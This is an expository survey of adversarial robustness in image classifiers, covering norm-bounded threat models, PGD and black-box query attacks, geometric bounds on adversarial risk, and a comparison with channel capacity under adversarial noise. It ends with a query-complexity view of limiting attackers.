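# Does adversarial vulnerability reflect the threat model? Limits on attacker queries and on permitted perturbations

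## The standard attack game: norms, knowledge and queries

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Most research concerns image classifiers, which use a picture's pixel values to assign it a label such as "panda" or "bus". The attacker usually starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters it slightly. The altered picture may look the same to a person, but the classifier labels it differently. Researchers have found similar failures in speech recognition, malware detection and language processing.

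*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to report this behaviour in deep neural networks. For every image they tried, an optimisation procedure found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label, and AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". A sizeable share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different pictures. Random noise did far less harm than optimised changes. About half of the handwritten digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while optimised changes roughly one sixteenth as large left none correct. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness.

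### The game as a formula

Before measuring how easily a model fails in this way, researchers fix a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, nobody can say which experiment would refute a claim that a model is robust. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

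Write x for the starting input, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. An untargeted attacker then looks for

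max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and ε is the norm bound, the largest permitted size. The inputs within this bound of x form the norm ball around x. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard the version of the game in which the defender sets the model's parameters to minimize the average of the attacker's maximum.

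The bound keeps the game from being trivial. Without it, an attacker could replace the panda with a bus, and the label "bus" would then be correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier could recover the label. A small ε is meant to guarantee that the picture still shows the labelled object.

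### Four ways to measure a change

The usual norms belong to one family. For a list of numbers v, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the p-norm as

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives l1 and l2. As p grows, the largest entry increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only that entry matters, which gives l-infinity. The l0 measure counts the nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, though the literature treats it as one.

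A greyscale image has four pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker changes it to (0.22, 0.49, 0.72, 0.90), so δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Working | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of pixels changed | three of four | 3 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 | 0.05 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) | 0.03 |
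| l-infinity | largest single change | max(0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0) | 0.02 |

Each norm describes a different kind of attacker. Under an l0 bound, the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, even from black to white, but must leave the rest unchanged. Under an l-infinity bound, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no more than ε.

The most common bound in the literature is an l-infinity bound of 8/255. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255, about 0.03, lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, so a pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this bound for CIFAR-10, a collection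 of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Carlini and Wagner made a leading undefended ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step in 255.

RobustBench also has an l2 track for CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.5. Neither this l2 ball nor the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 bound. But an attacker under the l2 bound can change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the l-infinity bound allows. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm and bound are given with it.

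### Projected gradient descent

A norm ball in thousands of dimensions is too large to search exhaustively, so attackers increase the loss step by step. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it with the same procedure that developers use to train the model. Under an l-infinity bound, the attack works as follows.

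1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value. Values below black or above white return to the valid range.
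5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times. The attacker may then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y))).

The method is called projected gradient descent, even though it increases the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 and a step of 2 on CIFAR-10. With these values, a pixel that starts at 120 and always moves upwards reaches 128 after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth.

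An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 99.2% accuracy, and the one-step attack with ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10 they trained a network on images produced by PGD, a defence known as adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Three attacks with the same norm bound, differing only in search effort, lowered its accuracy to 56.1% (the one-step attack), 50.0% (seven steps of PGD) and 45.8% (twenty steps of PGD).

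Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental and does not rule out isolated points of much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

### From full knowledge to labels alone

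PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the whole model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries an attacker can make is the query budget. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box access into score-based access, where the attacker receives the model's probability for each label, and decision-based access, where the attacker receives only the top label.

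With scores, queries can stand in for the gradient. In the method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, describe, the attacker draws a random direction u and submits two images, one nudged a small distance σ along u and one nudged the same distance the other way. If the target label scores higher on the first image, u is a useful direction, and the difference between the scores gives its weight. Over n random directions the estimate is

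gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] · u,

where P is the model's probability for the target label. The attacker puts this estimate in place of the true gradient and carries on with PGD, stepping so as to raise the target's probability.

The search is harder when the attacker sees only labels, because for most images a small change leaves the label the same and doesn't show which direction to move in. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may be pure noise, and moving towards the original. Each round tries a random step that stays about the same distance from the original, then a small step towards it, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. The final perturbations are about as small as those of the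 best gradient-based attacks of the time.

HopSkipJumpAttack wastes fewer queries. It first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary, where the label is about to flip. A small nudge from there changes the label about half the time, so the attacker submits many randomly nudged copies, multiplies each nudge by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. The average points approximately along the gradient. The attacker steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats the process.

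Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show how much each restriction hinders the attacker. They attacked an ImageNet classifier, choosing a random target label for each image and limiting the perturbation to 0.05 in the l-infinity norm.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
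| top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These query counts are for particular algorithms and for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. They show how many queries were enough, and later methods such as HopSkipJumpAttack need fewer. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on their own model and then uses it on the target, which may take no queries.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, rank these kinds of access. An attacker with the parameters can compute the scores, and one with the scores can determine the label, but neither step works in reverse. Their scheme also tracks how many queries remain when the attacker has access to scores or labels. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one spectrum, since the attacker comes to know the classifier's behaviour completely as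 the number of queries grows without limit.

### Risk, adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Głuch and Urbanke also give compact definitions of what the game measures. Let X be an input drawn at random and h(X) its true label. The risk of a model is the share of inputs it gets wrong as they come, and the adversarial risk is the share it gets wrong after the worst permitted perturbation:

R(f) = Pr[f(X) ≠ h(X)]

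AR(f, ε) = Pr[some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(X + δ) ≠ h(X)].

Suppose a model misclassifies 5 of 100 unmodified pictures, and for another 60 the norm ball around the picture contains at least one image that the model misclassifies. Its risk on the 100 pictures is 5% and its adversarial risk is 65%. Adversarial risk is never lower than risk, because the attacker is always allowed to leave a picture unchanged.

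In practice, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Croce and colleagues explain that computing the adversarial risk exactly is intractable even for very small networks. An attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker, and a weak attack makes a weak model look strong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that one ImageNet defence had 75% accuracy under the attack its developers had used, but 0% under a stronger attack with the same norm bound.

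To limit such errors, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, three using gradients and one using only queries. Under the common 8/255 bound, an attacker may shift each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255. After more than a decade of work on defences, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under this bound in Bunzel's (2026) survey, *VanillaBench*, has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

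### Two assumptions in dispute

That figure depends on two assumptions of the standard game: the attacker may change an input by at most ε, measured in a chosen norm, and may learn everything about the model. Researchers can vary either assumption independently. Ilyas and colleagues kept the l-infinity ball but denied the attacker access to the model's parameters. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, an attacker may rewrite a file as heavily as they like, as long as it still works as malware.

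Limits on queries and limits on permitted perturbations affect the result differently. The definition of adversarial risk includes ε but not the number of queries. If a norm ball contains a misclassified image, that image exists regardless of what the attacker knows, and a query limit can only make it harder to find. Changing which perturbations are permitted changes which images count as attacks.

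Researchers disagree about how much of the measured weakness comes from these assumptions and how much from the models. Głuch and Urbanke argue that the attacker is given too much knowledge, and that a model with adversarial examples all around may still be defensible against an attacker who cannot make enough queries to find them. Others hold that norms permit the wrong changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) takes this view and reports that people also failed on many of the perturbed images that had defeated a highly robust network. Gilmer and colleagues, as summarised by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, objected that the field was studying abstract scenarios with little bearing on any specific security problem, while real attackers follow different rules. Carlini and colleagues place the weakness in the model, and think it almost certain that one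 that fails under small norm-bounded changes will also fail under more realistic threats.

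## Worst-case errors, random errors and the comparison with channel capacity

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still have a misclassified input close to almost every input. For some kinds of data, this follows from geometry alone and holds for any imperfect classifier, so a strong enough attacker can make even a very accurate one fail on almost every input. Communication engineers have long studied a similar gap between channels that corrupt messages at random and channels that an adversary controls.

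### How an error rate of 1% becomes 50%

Suppose each bit in a 10,000-bit string is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50, so about 99.7% of strings have between 4,850 and 5,150 ones. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent parts is usually close to its typical value.

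Suppose a classifier labels every 10,000-bit string correctly except those with 5,116 ones or more. These strings have a count of ones at least 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and they make up about 1% of all strings. Half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, and an attacker can make the classifier mislabel any of these by changing at most 116 zeros to ones, or 1.2% of the bits. The risk is therefore 1%, but the adversarial risk under an l0 bound of 116 is 50%.

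Arranging the errors differently does not help the defender. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove this in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much a set must grow when one adds everything near it. Among sets with the same number of strings, Hamming balls, which contain every string within some number of flips of a centre, grow least. The error region in the example is the Hamming ball of all strings within 4,884 flips of the string of all ones. Any other region that holds 1% of the strings has at least as many strings within 116 flips of it as this ball does. The result applies to every classifier and every labelling of uniformly random bit strings.

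For long strings, the number of flips r that raises the error rate from μ to μ′ is approximately

r ≈ (√n / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)],

where n is the length and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 0.01 and μ′ = 0.5 the bracket is 2.33, and 2.33 standard deviations of 50 make about 116 flips. The formula gives these values for n = 10,000:

| Original error rate | Flips to reach 50% | Flips to reach 99% |
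|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 116 | 233 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 186 | 302 |
| 1 in 1 million | 238 | 354 |
| 1 in 100 million | 281 | 397 |

Reducing a classifier's error rate by a factor of a million makes its errors only 2.4 times as far away. The attacker needs to flip a smaller fraction of the bits in a longer string, because the number of flips grows with √n, where n is the string's length. For a million bits and an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs about 1,163 flips, or 0.12% of the string.

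Random flips do almost no harm. If a string has 5,000 ones, 116 random flips bring it into the error region only if every flip turns a zero into a one, and the probability of that is below one in 10³⁴. About half the flips usually add a one and the rest remove one, so the number of ones typically changes by only about 11. Averaged over all strings, the error rate stays at exactly 1%, because a uniformly random string is still uniformly random after random flips. The rate would also be 1% if every bit were set by a coin toss.

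The argument uses a stricter test of success than the adversarial risk defined earlier, which compares the model's answer with the label of the original input. Diochnos and colleagues count an attack only if the answer is also wrong for the altered input, and they show how much this choice matters. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when twenty particular bits are all 1, and a classifier has learned this rule perfectly. About ten flips, on average, change its answer, but they also change the correct label, so the classifier has no adversarial examples under the stricter test. Because the argument uses this test, the 50% in the bit-string example consists of real mistakes.

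The assumption about the data is less safe, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on one another, while the bits in the example are independent. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds, like all provable bounds published at the time, do not cover images. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has to start from a given string. An attacker who may submit any string can pick one that the model already gets wrong.

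### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, looked for the same effect in trained networks. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million test points.

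They then ran PGD, but after each step they projected the point back onto its own sphere rather than into a norm ball, so its correct label could never change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how such an accurate model can have errors so close to the points it classifies correctly. It squares its hidden units, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes. The classifier is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so coefficients that are too high and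 too low cancel out. An attacker prevents this cancellation by moving the point towards the axes whose coefficients are outside the range.

Ordinary training did not reward the network for fixing this. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell further while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

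Gilmer and colleagues also prove a bound like the one for bit strings. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in 10 million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to the largest average distance that their error rates allowed. On this data set, then, the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer errors.

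But a model can avoid errors entirely. With 50 million training points, the squaring network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that builds a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest sample, without standard network training. The theorem ties robustness to accuracy but limits neither, and the network with the 10⁻²⁰ error rate was fragile because its training had stopped just short of a perfect boundary.

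The theory fits real images less well. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of the images and whose average l2 distance from the images was 6.59. An ordinary trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Geometrically, they could have been about five times as far away, so most of the network's vulnerability came from how it had learned rather than from making errors at all. Adversarial training supports this, since it has made MNIST models more robust without making them more accurate.

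### Random noise and worst-case noise in a channel

In the standard problem of communication theory, a sender, Alice, wants to send a message to a receiver, Bob, over an unreliable link. She encodes the message as a longer string of n bits, the codeword, and the link corrupts some of them. The rate is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. The channel capacity is the highest rate at which Bob can reliably recover the message when the codewords are long.

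A channel's capacity depends on how errors arise. In the model of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, errors occur at random. In the model of Richard Hamming, who pioneered error-correcting codes, an adversary who knows the codeword chooses the most harmful errors, subject only to a limit on their number.

Erasures are the simplest kind of damage, because Bob can see which bits are missing. *Communication against restricted adversaries* (Sarwate, 2025) compares random and adversarial erasures on a link that loses a fraction p of the bits. The capacity is 1 − p if the erasures are random, but less than 1 − 2p if an all-knowing adversary chooses them. For p = 0.2, the capacity is 0.8 in the first case and below 0.6 in the second.

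If the link flips bits instead, Bob does not know which ones are wrong. Random flips with probability p leave a capacity of 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.1, the capacity against random errors is 0.53. Nobody knows the exact capacity against worst-case errors, but codes exist with a rate of 1 − H(2p), which is 0.28 at p = 0.1. Ruzomberka, Wang and Love (2023) give this as the best known rate in *Channel Capacity for Adversaries With Computationally Bounded Observations*. A codeword of 10,000 bits can carry about 5,300 message bits through 1,000 random flips, but codes known to exist guarantee only about 2,800 if an adversary chooses the flips. At p = 0.25, the capacity is still 0.19 against random errors but zero against the adversary, as Guruswami and Smith (2010) explain in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*.

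Suppose two codewords of 10,000 bits differ in 2,000 places. An adversary who can flip 1,000 bits can flip them all in those places, which puts the received string exactly halfway between the two codewords, so Bob can only guess. If the 1,000 flips are random, about 200 land in those places and 800 elsewhere. The received string then differs from the correct codeword in 1,000 places and from the other in about 2,600, so Bob can easily tell which was sent. To be safe against an adversary who can flip a fraction p of the n bits, Alice must keep every pair of codewords more than 2pn places apart, so she can use far fewer codewords. When p is 0.25 or more, codewords must differ in more than half of all places, and too few binary strings are that far apart to carry messages at any positive rate.

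The bit-string classifier failed for the same reason: chosen flips all push in one direction, while random flips mostly cancel or miss.

### Adversaries in between

Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Codes for Adversaries* that Shannon's model may be too optimistic for several existing and emerging communication systems, and Hamming's too pessimistic. They and others have studied adversaries who can corrupt as much of the transmission as in Hamming's model but have less knowledge or computing power. Small changes in what the adversary knows can restore all of the lost capacity.

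An oblivious adversary may know the code, and even the message, but chooses which bits to erase or flip without seeing the codeword. Alice can then communicate at rates up to the random-noise capacity, 1 − p for erasures and 1 − H(p) for flips, without sharing a secret with Bob. If the adversary knows the message, she must choose privately and at random among several codewords for it, because otherwise the message would reveal the codeword. Guruswami and Smith gave the first explicit codes for oblivious flips with efficient encoding and decoding at rates up to capacity.

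A causal adversary sees each bit as Alice sends it, but not the bits to come. For erasures, this reduces capacity to 1 − 2p. With a one-bit delay, the adversary must decide whether to erase each bit before seeing it, and capacity returns to 1 − p. Alice again needs private coin tosses to reach this rate. *The benefit of a 1-bit jump-start, and the necessity of stochastic encoding* (2016) proves that no code without them can beat 1 − 2p, even with the delay.

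Suresh, Ruzomberka and colleagues, in *Capacity and Coding Schemes for Binary Stochastic-Adversarial Channels with Feedback Snooping*, give a capacity formula for a causal adversary who may flip a fraction p of the bits. Under this formula, the adversary does no more harm than random noise up to a threshold, which is p ≈ 0.08 when the link has no other noise. Beyond that threshold, capacity falls linearly to zero at p = 0.25. At p = 0.1 it is 0.527, almost the same as the 0.531 under random noise, but at p = 0.2 it is 0.18, compared with 0.28 under random noise.

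A myopic adversary sees the whole codeword, but through noise of its own. In Sarwate's example, the adversary's copy lacks a fraction q of the bits. If q is greater than p, the adversary knows less about the codeword than Bob does, and Alice can still send at the full rate of 1 − p. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, that rate is 0.7, whereas an adversary with a perfect view would limit her to a rate below 0.4. When q is smaller than p, the capacity is more complicated to describe, and it is zero for q below 2p − 1.

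Limits on computing power help less than one might expect if the adversary still sees everything. Guruswami and Smith prove that for p above 0.25 no code gives a positive rate even against very simple adversaries, who decide whether to flip each bit by looking at that bit alone. The proof assumes that a single code must work against all such adversaries, because the harmful adversary depends on the code. Capacity returns to 1 − H(p) if Bob may answer with a short list of messages that includes the right one. Such codes exist even against an all-knowing adversary, and Guruswami and Smith found a way to make them practical to encode and decode when the adversary has limited computing time. In a related scheme, Alice signs each message with a cryptographic key, and Bob keeps the candidate on the list whose signature is valid.

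Ruzomberka and colleagues limit what the adversary can see. Their adversary must compute a summary of at most rn bits from the n-bit codeword in a reasonable time, and may then take unlimited time to choose which bits to flip. If r is below 1 − H(p) and Bob may fail on a tiny share of messages, capacity is the full 1 − H(p), even without shared secrets or private coin tosses. At p = 0.1, the adversary can thus learn up to 5,300 bits about a 10,000-bit codeword without reducing capacity.

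The most powerful remedy is a secret that Alice and Bob share. Guruswami and Smith describe a scheme in which Alice shuffles the positions of the codeword in a secret order and adds a string of secret random bits. The adversary sees only random bits, and when Bob undoes the shuffle, the bits the adversary flipped are scattered at random. Suresh and colleagues note that shared randomness makes the adversary no worse than random noise in most settings, but that the physical layer of today's wireless systems has no such secret. According to Sarwate, a very short secret would be enough, since the number of secret bits has to grow only with the logarithm of n.

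The table gives the capacities for bit flips, from the formulas above.

| Adversary | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0.53 | 0.19 | no |
| oblivious | 0.53 | 0.19 | no |
| sees a short enough, efficiently computed summary | 0.53 | 0.19 | no |
| causal | 0.53 | 0 | no |
| all-knowing | at least 0.28 | 0 | no |
| all-knowing, but Bob may return a short list | 0.53 | 0.19 | no |
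| sees everything except a shared secret | 0.53 | 0.19 | yes |

### From channels to classifiers

The norm-bounded attack game resembles Hamming's model in that the attacker has a fixed budget, sees everything and places the changes where they do the most harm. The pairing below is an inference from the definitions on the two sides, except for the last entry on the right, which comes from Głuch and Urbanke's work on query complexity.

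| Channel | Classification |
|---|---|
| message | correct label |
| codeword | original input |
| noise | perturbation |
| flip budget, pn | norm bound, ε |
| Bob's decoder | classifier |
| adversary sees the codeword | attacker sees the original input |
| adversary knows the code | attacker knows the model's parameters |
| secret | training sample and random choices made in training |

The restricted channel adversaries resemble some attackers on machine-learning models. Someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens fixes the perturbation before knowing what the camera will see, much as an oblivious adversary does. Someone who disturbs live speech has to act before hearing the end of the sentence, and so is close to a causal adversary. A query budget resembles the limited summary because each answer from a two-class model that returns only labels carries at most one bit, so q queries reveal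 at most q bits about the model. The channel results show that a worst-case figure can be a poor guide to what a slightly less informed adversary can do, but they do not prove that these attackers are weak.

The two fields also share a condition on distance. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) prove that the lowest possible adversarial risk equals the share of inputs one would have to remove so that the remaining classes are at least 2ε apart. If two inputs from different classes are closer than that, an attacker can move either of them to the point halfway between, and the classifier can give that point only one label, so it will be wrong about one of them. Similarly, a code is certain to correct t flips only if its codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 places. This comparison with codes is an inference, not part of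 their proof.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, compared the two fields directly by experiment. One of their systems compresses the data and protects them with a standard low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, designed for random noise. In the other, one neural network encodes the data as a signal and a second decodes it, and the two are trained together with channel noise. In both cases the adversary knows the whole system, sees the received signal and adds a disturbance to it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much power the disturbance needs to degrade the result by a given amount.

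The conventional system was more fragile than the neural networks. The attack on the conventional system searches for weak spots in the pattern of checks that links the bits of an LDPC code, while the attack on the networks uses gradient ascent, as PGD does. The adversary needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power against the networks to cause the same distortion in images or channel measurements.

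They explain the difference by the smoothness of the receiving network. Let G be the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input, D₀ the distortion without an attack and D₁ the distortion that the adversary wants. The power needed is then at least approximately

(√D₁ − √D₀)² / G².

Halving G quadruples the power. Training with noise keeps G small, because a receiver that magnified small disturbances would do badly in training. A better attack on either system could change the ratio of 14 to 16. Even so, the experiment shows that engineered codes designed for random noise also fail under chosen noise, so this fragility is not peculiar to neural networks. Guruswami and Smith give a milder case, in which some codes that reach Shannon's capacity against independent errors fail badly when the same errors arrive in long bursts.

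### Where the comparison breaks down

Alice designs her codewords, adding redundancy and spacing them as far apart as the adversary's budget requires. The developer of an image classifier can't choose what pandas and buses look like. Images are highly redundant, but nobody has arranged that redundancy to keep the classes apart under a particular norm. Some classes even overlap, so the same input could belong to either. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses this overlap to derive an upper bound on the accuracy that anyone can prove for a classifier under attack. The developer does have some freedom in how the network represents its labels. *Non-Stochastic Information Theory* (2019) mentions work that uses error-correcting codes for adversarial noise to make neural networks more robust.

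A shortage of capacity also cannot explain why image classifiers fail under changes of 8/255. Choosing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes takes 3.3 bits, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of eight bits each, or 24,576 bits. As a code, this would have a rate of about 0.00014, far below even the worst-case capacity for most budgets. If someone could design ten images as codewords, Bob could still tell them apart after an adversary flipped just under a quarter of all the bits.

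A better explanation is that the classifier is a poor decoder. Bob knows the code exactly, and in the worst case he fails because the received string is ambiguous. A classifier has learned its rule from examples and may fail on inputs that are not ambiguous. On the concentric spheres, the attacked point never left its own sphere, and a classifier that measured its distance from the centre would have labelled it correctly. Głuch and Urbanke point out that a cut at radius 1.15 withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.15. The errors on the spheres are therefore specific to particular trained models, whereas the loss of capacity in Hamming's model limits every decoder.

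Secrets also work differently in the two settings. Shuffling protects Alice's codeword because she applies it before the adversary sees anything, and Bob can undo it. In classification, the attacker works on the unshuffled image, and the defender can keep secrets only at the receiving end, in the training data or in the classifier's random choices.

A secret at the receiving end still has some value. In their 2019 paper, Głuch and Urbanke build a robust classifier by dividing the input space into random cells and giving every point in a cell the label that an existing classifier most often gives to data there. An attacker who knows the cell borders can push the input across the nearest one. If the attacker does not know where the borders are, the perturbation may well miss them, and the guarantee holds for perturbations about √d times as large, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10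 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Głuch and Urbanke call this attacker oblivious, but it sees the original input, which an oblivious adversary in a channel does not.

The guarantee assumes that the borders stay secret. An adversary on a channel usually gets one attempt per codeword and never learns what Bob decoded. Even when Suresh and colleagues let the adversary spy on Bob, it sees only the bits he receives. But someone who attacks a classifier through a public interface can send input after input and learn a little more from each label about where the borders lie.

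## The view that attackers should be limited in queries

If an attacker learns only a little from each label a classifier returns, the number of labels they can collect measures their strength, just as the norm bound does. Głuch and Urbanke base their argument on this idea. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum and ask how many queries an attacker needs to do about as much damage as one who knows everything about the classifier.

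One reason to limit the attacker is that robustness against an unlimited one may be unachievable. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are strings of bits and the correct label is either the first bit or the second, but the learner does not know which. In the training data the first two bits always agree, so either rule classifies ordinary inputs perfectly and no number of examples can show which is correct. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, and any classifier is wrong about it under one of them. The paper also proves that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can efficiently learn any non-trivial family of rules well enough to withstand a single flipped bit.

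Because of results like these, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) conclude in *Adversarial Robustness* that some limit on the attacker's power is probably inevitable. They would not limit the perturbations, because they think a model for real use must withstand almost any kind.

### The definition

The attack in Głuch and Urbanke's definition has two phases. The attacker first sends up to q queries to a model with two classes, choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. They then lose access to the model and must commit to a plan p, which assigns to every possible input x an altered input p(x) at most ε away in the l2 norm. The damage is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong once the plan has altered them:

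AR(f, p) = Pr[f(p(X)) ≠ h(X)].

The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, for at least 99% of training samples, achieve

AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε).

If an all-knowing attacker could make the model fail on 60% of inputs, the query-limited attacker has to reach 30%.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but does not know the training sample or any random choices made in training. An attacker who knew these could repeat the training, obtain the same model and attack it without any queries, so the definition's limit on queries would have no effect.

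Głuch and Urbanke had in mind an attack by Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker trains a copy of the target model on its answers, then uses the copy to prepare adversarial examples. HopSkipJumpAttack and similar methods instead start from one picture and use all their queries on it. As Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge, fooling a model on one given input is a separate problem, and it can take a very different number of queries.

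### Why q answers separate at most 2^q cases

An attacker's strategy forms a tree. The first query is at the root, each query has two possible answers that lead to different branches, and every path ends in a plan. Three queries give eight paths, so the attacker can end up with at most eight different plans. With q queries there are at most 2^q plans, no matter how the attacker chooses the queries.

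Now consider all the classifiers that training might have produced, weighted by their probability. Let s be the largest share of them against which any single plan succeeds. Together, 2^q plans succeed against a share of at most 2^q · s. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, this share must be at least 1 − κ, and so

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s).

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. If no plan works against more than one in a thousand of the possible classifiers, and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, the bound is log₂(990), or about 9.95, so the attacker needs at least ten queries. The same reasoning holds if the attacker must reach a fraction of the white-box damage other than half.

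Głuch and Urbanke state the proof in terms of entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an unknown outcome. The harder the decision boundary is to predict for someone who knows everything except the training sample and the random choices, the more queries the attacker needs. Their rule of thumb is that a decision boundary with higher entropy is better.
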